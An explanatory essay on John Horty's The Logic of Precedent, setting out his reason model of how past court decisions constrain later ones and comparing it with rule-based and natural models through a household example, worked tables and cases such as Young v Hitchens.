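# John Horty's The Logic of Precedent: how past decisions bind courts and what freedom they leave

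## The problem: how can a court be bound by rules it may change?

*The Logic of Precedent* is a book by the philosopher John Horty, of the University of Maryland, about how courts' past decisions bind later ones. Cambridge University Press published it online in January 2025 and in print, at 276 pages, the following month. Its subject is the common law, the body of law that courts in England, the United States and other countries have built up by deciding disputes one at a time. Much of the law of contract, trusts and compensation for injuries grew this way. Lawyers learn to argue from past decisions early in law school and do it every day, but theorists have struggled to explain how this reasoning works.

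In the book's *Introduction*, Horty asks how past cases constrain future decisions and how the common law balances that constraint against later courts' freedom to develop the law.

Horty answers in seven chapters and an appendix. In the first four chapters, he defines his theory, the reason model, compares it with its rivals and defends it, using only the notation of set theory. In the fifth and sixth, he rebuilds the theory inside default logic, a formal theory of reasoning with rules that hold unless something stronger defeats them. The seventh is about facts that come in degrees, such as a length of time. The appendix lists the example cases and checks the formal results. Horty describes the last three chapters as more tentative and says that many readers may want only the first four.

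Horty also claims, more broadly, that people reason this way outside the law, as when families work out house rules or speakers decide whether a vague word fits a new case.

### How a past case binds

A statute works like any other rule. Horty compares following one to sorting marbles. If the instructions are to put blue marbles in the blue bin, someone who puts a blue marble in the red bin has broken them. People can argue at length over what a statute means, but once they have settled that, it is clear how it constrains them.

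The common law has no such list of instructions. Courts work from reports of decided cases, and the doctrine of precedent, or stare decisis ("standing by things decided"), obliges them to follow those decisions. Lord Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said that without precedents justice would depend on the conscience of the individual judge. A court must follow a precedent even when it thinks the earlier court got the law wrong. In England the doctrine has been this strict only since the nineteenth century. It was strictest between 1898 and 1966, when the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered itself unable to overrule even its own past decisions.

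The part of a past case that binds is its ratio decidendi, the rule or reason on which the court rests its decision. Later courts need not follow the judge's other remarks, called obiter dicta. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. A trustee, who holds property on behalf of a beneficiary, wrongly gives it to someone who pays nothing but acts in good faith. The beneficiary sues to get it back and wins, on the ground that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, and has not paid for it, must return it. That ground is the ratio, and a later court whose case fits it should, on the face of things, reach the same result.

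A later court can avoid following a precedent in two ways. It can overrule the precedent, so that it no longer binds anyone, but only some courts have that power, depending on their place in the hierarchy. Or it can distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some relevant way. Suppose the next recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. A court may let her keep it because she has relied on having it and the first recipient had not, even though her case fits the earlier ratio completely. Every court can distinguish precedents, including those set by higher courts. England's Court of Appeal, for example, can distinguish the highest court's decisions even though it cannot overrule them.

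### Emma, Max and the television

Horty illustrates the problem with a household. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who has just turned nine, and Max, who is twelve. The parents have agreed to respect each other's decisions about the children. One night Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV. Emma has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. In effect, Jo has set a house rule that children aged nine or over can stay up and watch TV.

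The next day Max asks Jack the same thing. Max has also done his chores and left some of his dinner, but he has not done his homework. Jack says no, because of the homework. Max objects that he is well over nine and that the house has had a rule about this since last night.

Max has a respectable theory of law on his side, which Horty calls the serious rule model. On this view a court must follow a precedent's rule wherever the rule applies, unless the court has the power to overrule it and does so. Jack could perhaps overrule Jo, if the household gives him that authority, but he could not leave her rule standing and also refuse Max. The model has the usual attraction of rules, which is that people can predict what will happen to them because a whole class of cases gets the same treatment despite the differences between them. Its main defenders, the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily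 Sherwin, acknowledged in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004) that its principal drawback is that it seems to resist change, and they proposed refinements to make reform easier. A more basic difficulty is that common law courts ordinarily distinguish cases, and on the serious rule model they should not.

Horty thinks most theorists would side with Jack. They hold what he calls the standard model, on which later courts may modify a precedent's rule so that it doesn't apply where it shouldn't. Edward Levi gave the classic statement in a 1949 monograph on legal reasoning: "the rules change as the rules are applied." The idea is much older than the common law. Aristotle held that any general law will sometimes give the wrong answer, and compared the remedy to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone.

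On the standard model, Jack's decision changes the law of the household in two ways. It adds a new rule, that children who have not done their homework cannot stay up and watch TV. It also amends Jo's rule, which now lets children aged nine or over stay up unless they have failed to do their homework.

But if Jack can rewrite Jo's rule whenever he dislikes the result, the rule does not constrain him. The legal scholar A. W. B. Simpson called this a paradox in 1961. People want rules so that decisions will be consistent, but rules that change from case to case seem unable to provide that.

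Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, set out the standard reply in 1979, building on Simpson's work. Later courts may modify earlier rules, but only within two limits, which Horty names the Raz/Simpson conditions:

1. The modification may only add restrictions, so that the new rule is narrower than the old one.
2. The new rule must still support the outcome of the case in which the old rule first appeared, and of every later case in which a court relied on it.

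Jack's amendment passes both tests. An exception for undone homework narrows Jo's rule, and Emma, who had done her homework, still gets her television.

Suppose Jack had instead rewritten the rule so that girls can stay up and watch TV. This would also have excluded Max, and Emma would still have won. But the new rule covers a seven-year-old girl, whom Jo's rule did not cover, so it is not a narrowing and fails the first condition. Or suppose he had written that children aged nine or over can stay up if they have finished their dinner. That rule is narrower than Jo's, and it excludes Max, who did not finish his dinner. But Emma did not finish hers either, so the new rule no longer supports the decision in her favour and fails the second condition.

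### Why only these changes?

So Jo's rule does constrain Jack, because there are changes he cannot make to it. Horty is not satisfied with this answer, and his objection sets up the book. A court presumably modifies a rule only when it believes the new version is better, so why should it consider only narrower rules? The best rule might be broader than the old one, or even one on which Emma should have gone to bed. The Raz/Simpson conditions forbid both changes, and nothing in the standard model explains why courts should accept these conditions instead of others, or none.

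Lamond identifies the same gap in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starting from legal practice. If distinguishing is a power to amend rules, the common law lets every lower court amend the rules of the courts above it, but only by narrowing them, and only if the narrowed rule still supports the earlier result. It is unclear why anyone would design such a power. Leggatt agrees. He accepts that this account logically reconciles rules with distinguishing, but he does not think it describes what lawyers understand themselves to be doing. Lawyers say that the law has changed when a court overrules a case, but mostly not when it distinguishes one. They tend to think that the law contained the exception all along, even though the earlier court never mentioned it.

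Theorists have tried to make this power seem less odd. Raz suggested that the later court should make only the change that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Lamond replies that courts often draw distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and do not typically start from a presumption that they should follow it. He relies on general knowledge of how courts work, not a count of cases, though the testimony of one judge, Leggatt, supports him. Neither proposal would answer Horty's question either. A presumption against change, for example, does not explain why the permitted changes all narrow the rule.

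One could also escape the puzzle by denying that past decisions have any special authority, as the natural model does. Alexander and Sherwin (2008), in *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law*, describe it as the view that courts decide what outcome is best, all things considered, and give earlier decisions only the weight they naturally command. Jack would then ask whether a twelve-year-old with unfinished homework ought to be watching television. Jo's ruling last night would matter only if, for example, Max had been counting on it or would feel cheated. Otherwise, Jack could ignore it.

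The natural model avoids the puzzle about modifying rules because it holds that precedents carry no binding rules. But it also gives up most of the doctrine of precedent, since a judge who thinks an earlier decision was wrong, and sees no harm in departing from it, has no reason to follow it. Alexander and Sherwin nevertheless hold that the only two plausible accounts of common law reasoning are the natural model and the serious rule model, in which judges use natural reasoning when the rules don't settle a case. If they are right, the standard model, which most theorists prefer, is unstable.

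### From Lamond's proposal to the reason model

Horty's way past this choice starts from Lamond (2005). *Do Precedents Create Rules?* argues that precedents do not make rules at all. On this view, a court decides which side has the better reasons on the facts before it, and the ratio identifies the facts that were enough to justify the decision in the context of that case. Later courts must treat the decision as correct on its facts. If the facts of a later case differ, as they usually will, the court judges for itself whether the difference matters. It must therefore either follow the precedent or distinguish it, and distinguishing it does not amend a rule.

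This fits the household well. Jo judged that Emma's age was reason enough to let her stay up despite her unfinished dinner. Jack has to accept that judgment, so he cannot refuse Max over the dinner alone. Emma left hers too, and refusing on that ground would imply that Jo had decided wrongly. Jack could still refuse because of the homework, which Jo never had to weigh.

Lamond's proposal has a weak spot, which he discusses himself. If Jack thinks Jo was plainly wrong about Emma, he could seize on any difference at all, such as a longer programme tonight, and refuse Max because of it. Lamond answers that the difference must itself make for a better argument against the earlier result than the original facts did. Alexander has argued that judges cannot, in general, make comparisons of this kind. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argued that Lamond misdescribes Raz's opposing account of precedent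 in important ways. In 2005 the proposal also lacked a precise statement of when a later decision is consistent with an earlier assessment of reasons, which Horty set out to supply.

Horty had already discussed the a fortiori model, then called the "result model", in a 2004 paper. Under this model, a precedent binds only when the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won. In 2011 he published the first version of the reason model, which combined Lamond's idea with tools from artificial intelligence and law, a field in which researchers build formal models of legal reasoning. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) presented two models of precedent that look quite different, proved that they are equivalent, and argued that courts are best thought of as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. More papers followed before the book, and other authors took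 up the theory. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) called it "popular" and named Adam Rigoni, Gabriel Broughton and Ilaria Canavotto among those who had modified or extended it.

Horty claims that the reason model uses no binding rules and yet explains why the Raz/Simpson conditions are the right ones. On this model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it relied on above the reasons that favoured the losing side. Later courts may decide as they think best, provided their decisions are consistent with earlier courts' rankings.

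## How the reason model defines constraint

To make this idea exact, Horty describes each dispute as a list of factors, which are legally significant facts that each favour one side. He borrows this method from Kevin Ashley's HYPO and Vincent Aleven's CATO, two early programs in artificial intelligence and law for arguing from past cases. In a dispute over a stolen trade secret, for example, the fact that the plaintiff had taken security measures favours her, while the fact that anyone could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart favours the defendant.

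A fact situation is the set of all factors present in a dispute. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side, so one fact situation can contain several reasons for each side. A case consists of a fact situation, an outcome, and a rule linking that outcome to the reason the court relied on. That reason must be present in the facts and favour the side that won. A case base is the set of past cases that bind a court.

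In the household example, two factors favour letting a child stay up to watch TV: being nine or over (A) and having done the chores (C). Two count against it: having left some dinner (D) and not having done the homework (H). Emma's fact situation is {A, C, D}, Jo relied on {A}, and the outcome was TV. This encoding simplifies the story. Emma had done her homework, but this is recorded only by the absence of H, and Max's being twelve counts no more than being nine would.

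### From one decision to a ranking

Jo's decision ranks some reasons below others. On Horty's definition, a reason U for the losing side ranks below a reason V for the winning side, written U < V, when two conditions hold:

1. Every factor in U was present in the case.
2. V contains every factor in the reason the court relied on.

The first condition is included because the court's reason prevailed over everything on the other side, taken together or separately. The second assumes that adding factors in a side's favour never weakens its reason. In Emma's case D was the only factor against her, and the reasons that contain A are {A} and {A, C}, so {D} < {A} and {D} < {A, C}. The decision does not rank {D} against {C}, because Jo never said that doing the chores would have been enough.

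A case base ranks one reason below another if at least one of its cases does. It is inconsistent if it ranks some pair of reasons both ways, and consistent otherwise. Horty uses consistency to define constraint. Given a consistent case base, a court may decide for one side on a given reason if adding the new case would leave the case base consistent. The court must decide for one side if it may not decide for the other on any reason.

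Max's fact situation is {A, C, D, H}. These are some of Jack's options:

| Decision | Reason | Some of the rankings it would add | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | {H} | {A} < {H} | Yes |
| Refuse | {D} | {A} < {D} | No, because Jo's decision gives {D} < {A} |
| Refuse | {D, H} | {A} < {D, H} | Yes |
| Allow | {A} | {H} < {A} | Yes |

So Jack may say yes or no, as long as he does not refuse because of the dinner alone.

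If Max had done his homework, Jack would have had to say yes, because {D} would have been the only reason for refusing. This would hold even if Max had skipped his chores, since Jo didn't rely on Emma's chores. If Jo had cited {A, C} instead of {A}, the only ranking would have been {D} < {A, C}, and if a child had skipped the chores, Jack could have sent that child to bed for not finishing dinner. As Mullins points out, the more factors a court includes in its reason, the less its decision constrains later courts.

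Mullins also gives a legal example. An airline refuses to let a passenger bring his crocodile on board, and he sues for discrimination. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which favours him, but the court finds for the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. The next passenger's dog is also restrained and poses such a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court can't rely on the restraint to find for her, because the first court ranked it below the risk, but it can rely on her need for the dog's assistance. In general, when a precedent's reason is present in the new facts, a court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, which in the reason model means relying on a reason that includes at least one factor the earlier case lacked.

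### Gaps and circles in the ordering

The ordering leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. After Emma's case, for example, no court has compared {A} with {H}. The ordering also never ranks two reasons for the same side against each other, because each ranking comes from a contest between opposing sides.

The ordering is also not transitive. In a transitive ordering, such as height, if one thing ranks below a second and the second below a third, then the first ranks below the third. Rankings drawn from cases need not work this way. Suppose that Jack refuses Max on {H}, so that the household now has both {D} < {A} and {A} < {H}. Then a seven-year-old cousin, who has no chores, comes to stay while the children's grandmother is also visiting. Her visit (G) is a reason to let him stay up. On the first night he has not done his homework, but Jo lets him stay up because of the visit, so {H} < {G}.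 On the second night he has done his homework but left his dinner, and he asks Jack.

The rankings now form a chain, {D} < {A} < {H} < {G}. If the ordering were transitive, {D} would rank below {G} and Jack would have to say yes. On Horty's definition he may refuse, because neither parent has weighed an unfinished dinner against a grandmother's visit. Whether the ordering is transitive therefore determines whether a court can be bound by a comparison that no earlier court has made.

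One argument for requiring transitivity is that a person who ranked reasons in a circle would seem confused. If Jack refuses, the household's rankings form a circle, but neither parent has to be confused. Jo made the first and third rankings in the chain, and Jack made the second and would close the circle by refusing. Each parent's own rankings fit an orderly set of views, and the circle appears only when they are combined. A common law court inherits rankings from many judges with different values, and Horty has suggested that transitivity may be too strong a requirement for it. Without this requirement, however, a case base can count as consistent even if it contains a circle.

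### When past cases already conflict

Horty's definition of a permitted decision assumes that the past cases are consistent, but real ones may not be, for instance because a judge overlooked a precedent. If a court applied the definition to an inconsistent case base, it would find every decision forbidden, since no new case can remove the old conflict. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), Horty suggested that such a court need only avoid adding new inconsistencies. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), Canavotto proved that under this revised definition a court always has some permitted decision and never has to decide for both sides at once. When the past cases are consistent, the revised definition gives the same answers as the original.

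In her example, three people have moved abroad and want to change their tax domicile. Each has spent only a month in the new country and has a permanent job there. Mr A lost because of his short stay. Mrs B, who had also opened a bank account in the new country, won because of her job. These decisions conflict, since the first ranks the short stay above the job and the second does the reverse. Mr C, whose case is now before the court, still owns a house in his home country.

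The court must decide against Mr C. A decision for him would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. Mr A's case already implies the opposite, because it ranked the short stay alone above the job. Mrs B's case does not help Mr C, because she won without a house counting against her. Only a decision for Mr C would therefore create a new conflict.

Canavotto turned this into a general test. A past case defeats a proposed decision if it came out the other way, its reason is present in the new facts, and the court's proposed reason was present in the old ones. A past case supports the decision if it came out the same way, on the same reason or part of it, despite all the opposing factors present now. The court may not make a decision that some past case defeats and none supports. The test is practical because the court only has to compare its proposed decision with each past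 case, instead of checking every pair of opposing reasons. With ten factors on each side, there are about a million such pairs.

Sometimes every available decision has both defeaters and supporters. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters. But two decisions can tie on both counts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo 2025) gives an example involving trade secrets. In one case the plaintiff won because she had taken security measures, although she had told outsiders the secret and the product could be reverse-engineered. In another, the plaintiff had taken the same measures and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving her, yet the defendant won because the product could be reverse-engineered. A third case has all four factors. Canavotto's test allows the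 court to decide it either way, because each decision has one past case for it and one against.

Lawyers would want to know which court decided each case and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, had already built both into a model of precedent. Their model drops cases that a court has since overruled and cases decided *per incuriam* (in ignorance of a binding precedent). If the remaining cases conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. This is closer to legal practice than counting, which gives every precedent the same weight. Others have kept Horty's suggestion and built on it. For example, *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025) adapts a method for explaining decisions through arguments so that it works with conflicting precedents.

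### What the model takes for granted

The reason model applies only after someone has gone through the evidence, decided which facts matter and listed them as factors, which is much of a lawyer's work. The parties might argue for days about whether a particular dog is a safety risk, but the model takes the answer as given. It also assumes that each factor always favours the same side, so it can't represent a grandmother's visit as both a reason to let one child stay up and a reason to get another to bed early.

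The third assumption is that courts go from factors to outcome in a single step, which is why Mullins calls the model "flat". But courts often take several steps. They might first decide that the owner of some information took reasonable care of it, then that it was a trade secret, and then who wins. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty defend a version of the reason model with intermediate factors, which lie between the basic facts and the main issues.

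The intermediate steps can change the result. Suppose Jo ruled that a child who had not done her homework was being irresponsible. Jack later ruled that a nine-year-old who had broken a lamp was being irresponsible, and that her irresponsibility outweighed her age. Now a nine-year-old who has not done her homework asks to stay up. If the intermediate finding of irresponsibility counts, the two rulings together require a refusal. If only the basic facts count, the parents are free to decide either way, because nobody has weighed homework against age.

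In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (2023), Bench-Capon drew on cases of this kind and others where the flat model binds but the layered one does not. He concluded that only the basic facts should constrain courts, although intermediate factors are invaluable for explaining their reasoning. He mainly objects that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. Breaking a lamp may show much more irresponsibility than skipping homework, and a ruling that irresponsibility outweighs age does not reflect this difference. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025), however, maintains that a layered version of the a fortiori model can handle his examples.

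### Constrained natural reasoning

The definitions so far determine which decisions a court may make, but not how it should choose among them. Horty argues that the court should reason as anyone would, by its own sense of what matters, except where past cases have already fixed the ranking of reasons. He calls this constrained natural reasoning and makes it precise with default logic, whose rules, called defaults, give way to stronger ones.

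In *Young v Hitchens*, an English case from 1844, Young, a commercial fisherman, had nearly closed his net around some pilchards in open water when Hitchens rowed up, disturbed the fish and caught them himself. One default supports a decision for Young because he was earning his living. Another supports a decision for Hitchens because Young never had possession of the fish. Both defaults apply, but they support opposite decisions, so the court has to rank them.

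In the version of default logic that Horty uses, the ranking is itself a conclusion that other defaults support. A judge who cares more about economic activity than about legal certainty might have a default that puts earning a living above the lack of possession. Deciding by her own values alone, she would find for Young, while a judge with the opposite values would find for Hitchens.

The court found for Hitchens because Young had never had possession. Suppose a later judge bound by that decision has a case with only the same two factors. She has to rank them as the 1844 court did, whatever she thinks of their importance. If the fisherman in her case had also been fishing on his own land, she could weigh that extra factor as she saw fit.

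Horty proves that when courts reason in this way, treating past rankings as absolute, they reach decisions that the reason model permits. He built the model without binding rules, but this result lets him restate it as a theory of rules that can have exceptions. He also allows for softer constraints from precedents that are persuasive but not absolute.

Constrained natural reasoning also restricts a judge more than the definition of a permitted decision does. By that definition, Jack may cite the homework as his reason for refusing to let Max stay up, even if he doesn't care about homework and is really annoyed about the dinner. But if he reasons honestly from his own priorities and Jo's ranking, he has to let Max stay up, because Jo has already ruled that the dinner, his only real objection, is not enough.

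### Words with open texture

Horty applies the same method to the meanings of words. Many words have what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in 1945 called open texture. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick 2023) defines a word as open-textured if there is some object to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even given all the facts, including how people use the word. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

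On Horty's account, settling whether something is a vehicle is like deciding a case. The two sides are "vehicle" and "not a vehicle", and the object's features are the factors. Suppose the first dispute is about a bicycle. It carries a person and travels on roads, which favour "vehicle", but it has no engine, which favours "not a vehicle". The park keeper rules that it is not a vehicle because it has no engine.

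Roller skates also carry a person and have no engine. The keeper has already ranked the lack of an engine above carrying a person, so anyone who respects the first ruling must conclude that roller skates are not vehicles. A horse-drawn carriage has no engine, but it is heavy enough to injure people on the paths. The keeper has not yet weighed that factor, so the next ruling could go either way. Each decision settles how the word applies to some new objects and leaves others open.

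The account fits a court interpreting a statute, because the court has to follow earlier courts' interpretations. It fits ordinary conversation less well, because speakers can ignore how someone else used a word before. The account applies there only if speakers treat one another's uses as precedents, much as Jack and Jo agreed to do with their decisions about the children.

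## What freedom courts keep and how case law grows

Under the reason model, a court may depart from a precedent that applies to its case if its reason for doing so includes at least one factor that the precedent lacked, because the earlier court never weighed that reason.

The court has to pass this test against every past case that went the other way. If *Young v Hitchens* were the only precedent, a court could decide either way about a later fisherman who lost his catch to a rival while fishing on his own land. But in *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble won against a man who had fired guns to scare ducks off Keeble's land, although Keeble did not possess the ducks. On one common reading, the court relied on his ownership of the land, and so ranked it above the lack of possession. A court bound by both cases must find for the later fisherman. It can again decide either way if the rival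 has something in his favour that Hickeringill lacked, such as fishing for a living.

The new reason can distinguish a case from each precedent in a different way. Suppose Jo had let Emma stay up despite her unfinished dinner, and another nine-year-old despite her undone homework, both times because of age. Jack could not refuse Max because of the dinner alone or the homework alone, but he could refuse because of both together, since neither earlier child had both an unfinished dinner and undone homework.

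### Why the two models permit the same decisions

The main result of Horty's 2015 paper, restated in the book, is that the reason model and the standard model permit exactly the same decisions. Courts rewrite earlier rules only in the standard model, where they must follow the Raz/Simpson conditions.

To see why the results match, suppose Jack refuses to let Max stay up and then has to reconcile this with Jo's rule that children aged nine or over can stay up. The rule covers Max, so Jack must add his reason for refusing to the rule as an exception.

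| Jack's reason | Jo's rule becomes: aged nine or over, unless the child... | Does Emma still get her television? | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | has not done the homework | Yes | Permitted |
| {D} | has left some dinner | No, because she left some | Forbidden |
| {D, H} | has done neither | Yes, because she had done her homework | Permitted |

In the last row, "neither" means neither finishing dinner nor doing the homework. An exception can only narrow a rule, so Jack always meets the first Raz/Simpson condition. He breaks the second only if his exception also covers Emma, which it does when every factor in his reason was present in her case. The reason model forbids his decision in exactly the same circumstances. The same argument applies to any later case in which a parent relied on Jo's rule.

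Jack's own rule may also need an exception. Suppose he refuses to let a seven-year-old stay up because she left some of her dinner, even though she did her chores. A rule that children who leave their dinner cannot stay up would also apply to Emma, so it needs an exception for children aged nine or over. The seven-year-old is too young for the exception, so Jack's decision stands. He has ranked dinner above chores, which is consistent with Jo's ranking of age above dinner.

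This explains why courts should accept these conditions and no others. If Jack is only deciding Max's case consistently with Jo's ranking, he isn't trying to improve her rule, so the question of why he may improve it only in certain ways doesn't arise. If someone later writes the household's decisions down as rules, Jo's rule will have gained an exception and Emma's result will still stand. Replacing Jo's rule with one that lets girls stay up would instead erase her judgment that age outweighs an unfinished dinner and credit her with a judgment about girls that she never made. And if Jack thinks some seven-year-olds should stay up as well, he doesn't have to broaden Jo's rule. He can let one stay up when she asks, and give his reason then.

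The two models permit the same decisions, and Mullins (2020), in *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint*, proved that the reason model is also equivalent to a third, in which a precedent excludes opposing reasons instead of outranking them. On that view, Jack may think the dinner matters enormously, but he may not refuse a nine-year-old because of it. Mullins argues that this is consistent with how it feels to be bound by precedent. Since all three models permit the same decisions, the choice among them has to rest on how well each explains what courts are doing. Horty prefers the reason model partly because it gives judges a recognisable way to reason, and partly because it separates distinguishing from overruling.

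### How decisions accumulate

The household has four factors, two on each side. They give three possible reasons for letting a child stay up and three for refusing, which makes nine pairs of opposing reasons to rank. Emma's case ranked two of them. At that point, if a nine-year-old had done her chores and eaten her dinner but not done her homework, {A, C, H}, her parents could have either let her watch television or refused.

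Then Jack refuses Max because of the homework. Max was over nine and had done his chores, so this decision ranks the homework above age, above chores and above the two combined. It also ranks the homework and dinner together above each of these, so the decision adds six ranked pairs in all. Now both parents must refuse the girl. After two decisions, only chores against dinner remains unranked, so the parents are free to decide either way only when a child under nine has done the chores but left some dinner.

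Jack could have settled less by refusing Max because of the dinner and the homework together. He would then have ranked only three new pairs, and the girl's case would still be open.

The order of the decisions also matters. Suppose Max had asked Jo instead, and Jo, who cares most about age, had let him stay up because he was over nine. That would have ranked the homework below age. If the girl then asked Jack, he would have to let her stay up, although he would otherwise have refused. Whether she stays up therefore depends on which parent Max asked, even though the parents, their values and the children are the same in both versions.

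Unless a court overrules an earlier decision, new decisions can add rankings but cannot remove any, so once the case base requires an outcome on certain facts, that outcome stays required. Courts regain some freedom when a case includes a factor that the earlier cases lacked, such as the grandmother's visit.

### Distinguishing adds and overruling removes

When Jack refused Max because of the homework, he distinguished Emma's case. Jo's ranking of age above the dinner remained in force, and Jack added his own rankings to it. Mullins, following Horty, calls distinguishing "constructive" for this reason. If Jack had overruled Jo, her decision would have dropped out of the case base along with its rankings, and he could have refused Max because of the dinner alone. A court can also reread a precedent as resting on more facts than the original court cited, which is called restrictive reinterpretation.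 Horty counts this as overruling because it too removes rankings.

Overruling a single case may change nothing, because a ranking survives if another case supports it. Suppose Jack has refused Max because of the homework and then refused the nine-year-old girl for the same reason. If the parents overrule only Max's case, the homework still outranks age because of the girl's case, so they would have to overrule both to remove that ranking.

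The standard model treats both distinguishing and overruling as changes to rules, so it has trouble explaining why every court may distinguish precedents but so few may overrule them. *A Precedent Based Critique of Legal Positivism* makes this objection to Raz, who treats distinguishing as a kind of legal change. It argues that he gets the law wrong, because lower courts have no general power to amend it, and that courts engage in small-scale moral reasoning when they distinguish the precedents of higher courts. Its examples are Indiana cases on what landowners must do for other people's benefit. Both points are compatible with the reason model. When a lower court distinguishes a precedent, it uses its own judgment about a conflict of reasons that no court has ranked, and it leaves the higher court's ranking unchanged.

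The reason model does not fully match what lawyers believe, however. Leggatt reported that lawyers tend to think the law contained the exception all along, but on the reason model it did not. Before Jack's ruling, nothing in the household's decisions made homework more important than age, and he could have ruled the other way.

### Persuasive precedents and higher courts

Courts also read decisions that they are free to reject. An English judge deciding a dispute over a hunted fox might consult *Pierson v Post*, an early nineteenth-century case from New York. Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it, and Post lost because he had never possessed it. The judge may find the decision persuasive, but it does not bind her.

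Horty models such cases with default logic. The New York decision gives the judge a default for ranking the lack of possession above the value of hunting foxes. Her own values may give her another default for the opposite ranking. If the precedent were binding, its default would always prevail. Because it is only persuasive, she has to decide how much her respect for the New York court should count against her own view, and the precedent may decide the matter if that view is weak. Horty uses the same framework for overruling, in which a court with the power to overrule can depart from a ranking that would otherwise control its decision. Mullins has since suggested combining his model with Horty's, so that binding precedents exclude opposing reasons while persuasive ones affect only how a judge ranks them.

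Whether a precedent binds also depends on which court is deciding the case. Di Florio and colleagues point out that a decision of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the other way round. Courts at different levels therefore work from different case bases, even when they face the same question. If the children's grandmother owned the house and her rulings bound both parents, Jack's ruling on homework would bind Jo but not the grandmother.

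Horty's basic definitions leave all this out, and they let a court distinguish a higher court's precedent as freely as its own. Gabriel Broughton's *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* (2019) binds courts more tightly to higher courts' decisions than to their own. A model with levels also has to deal with lower courts that disobey. Di Florio and colleagues describe an earlier approach in which, if the case base contains a decision that defied a higher court, the precedents can no longer force any outcome in a new case. Their own model drops such decisions, which seems better because otherwise one disobedient judge could free all the others from precedent.

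### The case for a shared ranking

Horty also argues that following precedent is a reasonable way to run a legal system. Horty states the point in terms of social coordination, and the argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Most disputes present reasons on both sides, so a court cannot decide them without ranking some reasons above others.
2. Judges have different values and would often rank the same reasons differently.
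3. The courts' decisions affect a whole community, which needs a shared ranking to support them. Otherwise the result depends on which judge hears the case.
4. Nobody can write the whole ranking in advance, because there are too many combinations of factors and some factors have not come up yet.
5. Courts can build the ranking bit by bit if each one ranks the reasons in the case before it and respects the rankings that other courts have already made.

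Horty (2025) calls the result a "group priority ordering among reasons". It may not match any one person's values. In the household, Jo added the ranking of age above dinner and Jack added the ranking of homework above age, but each parent might have preferred a different list. Horty thinks the procedure is one sensible way to combine many people's values, but he does not say it is the best.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth leaves room for other ways of building a ranking. A legislature could write a ranking for a whole area of law, and often does. Raz held that when existing rules do not clearly settle a case, courts should act just as legislators do and adopt the rules they judge best. Mullins adds that a court has authority only over the dispute before it, so its rule should not be broader than that dispute requires. This restriction helps Horty's argument, because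 a court that ranks only the reasons in front of it has heard both sides argue about them, and it leaves other reasons to courts that will have heard arguments about those.

### Early and mistaken decisions

The procedure gives a lot of power to whoever decides first. Alexander and Sherwin object to theories that make courts treat mistaken decisions as correct, because the mistakes then shape later decisions. Suppose Jo was tired and let Max stay up because of his age, without considering his homework. The homework was still one of the facts, so under the model it counts as outweighed. From then on, neither parent can refuse a nine-year-old because of homework alone, even if both think homework should outweigh age.

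Horty replies that the ranking has to be shared and sensible but need not be the best one available. This is convincing when people mainly need to know how courts will decide, but less so when the ranking is unjust, since the people who lose because of it gain little from knowing that every judge will apply it.

The model does limit how far a mistake can spread. Jo weighed age against dinner and homework, so if a child has also broken a lamp, Jack is free to refuse. Under Alexander and Sherwin's serious rule model, Jo's rule would cover that child too. In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, Rigoni (2014) argues more generally that the rule theorists' criticisms apply at least as well to their own theories, and that Horty and Lamond have especially strong answers to them. Alexander and Sherwin could still say that a strict rule offers predictability in return for its mistakes, and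 that a precedent that any new factor can defeat offers much less.

### Can a court always find a difference?

No two disputes are quite alike, so a judge who dislikes a precedent can usually point to something new. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten factors could favour the side that lost in the precedent, and each is present at random in half of all cases. Even when the precedent's reason is present in a new case, the chance that the new case has no opposing factor the precedent lacked is (3/4)^10, or about 6%, so the judge could distinguish the precedent about 94% of the time.

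Courts usually have more than one precedent to consider, though. If there were fifty like this one, all decided for the same side for the same reason, they would bind a new case with five of the ten opposing factors about 80% of the time, because at least one of the fifty would probably have had all five. A court is therefore much freer in a new area of law than in one with a long line of similar decisions.

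To distinguish an earlier case, a court needs a factor that favours the other side, not just any difference. The list of factors can be fairly short. Aleven, for example, used 26 basic factors to analyse 147 trade secrets cases.

A judge who distinguishes a case on a trivial difference is also bound by that decision in later cases. Suppose Jack refuses Max because tonight's programme is long. He has now ranked the programme's length above being nine and having done the chores. If a child with only those two points in her favour later asks to watch a long programme, he must refuse her, even if he wants to say yes. Constrained natural reasoning would also rule out this reason unless he sincerely held it.

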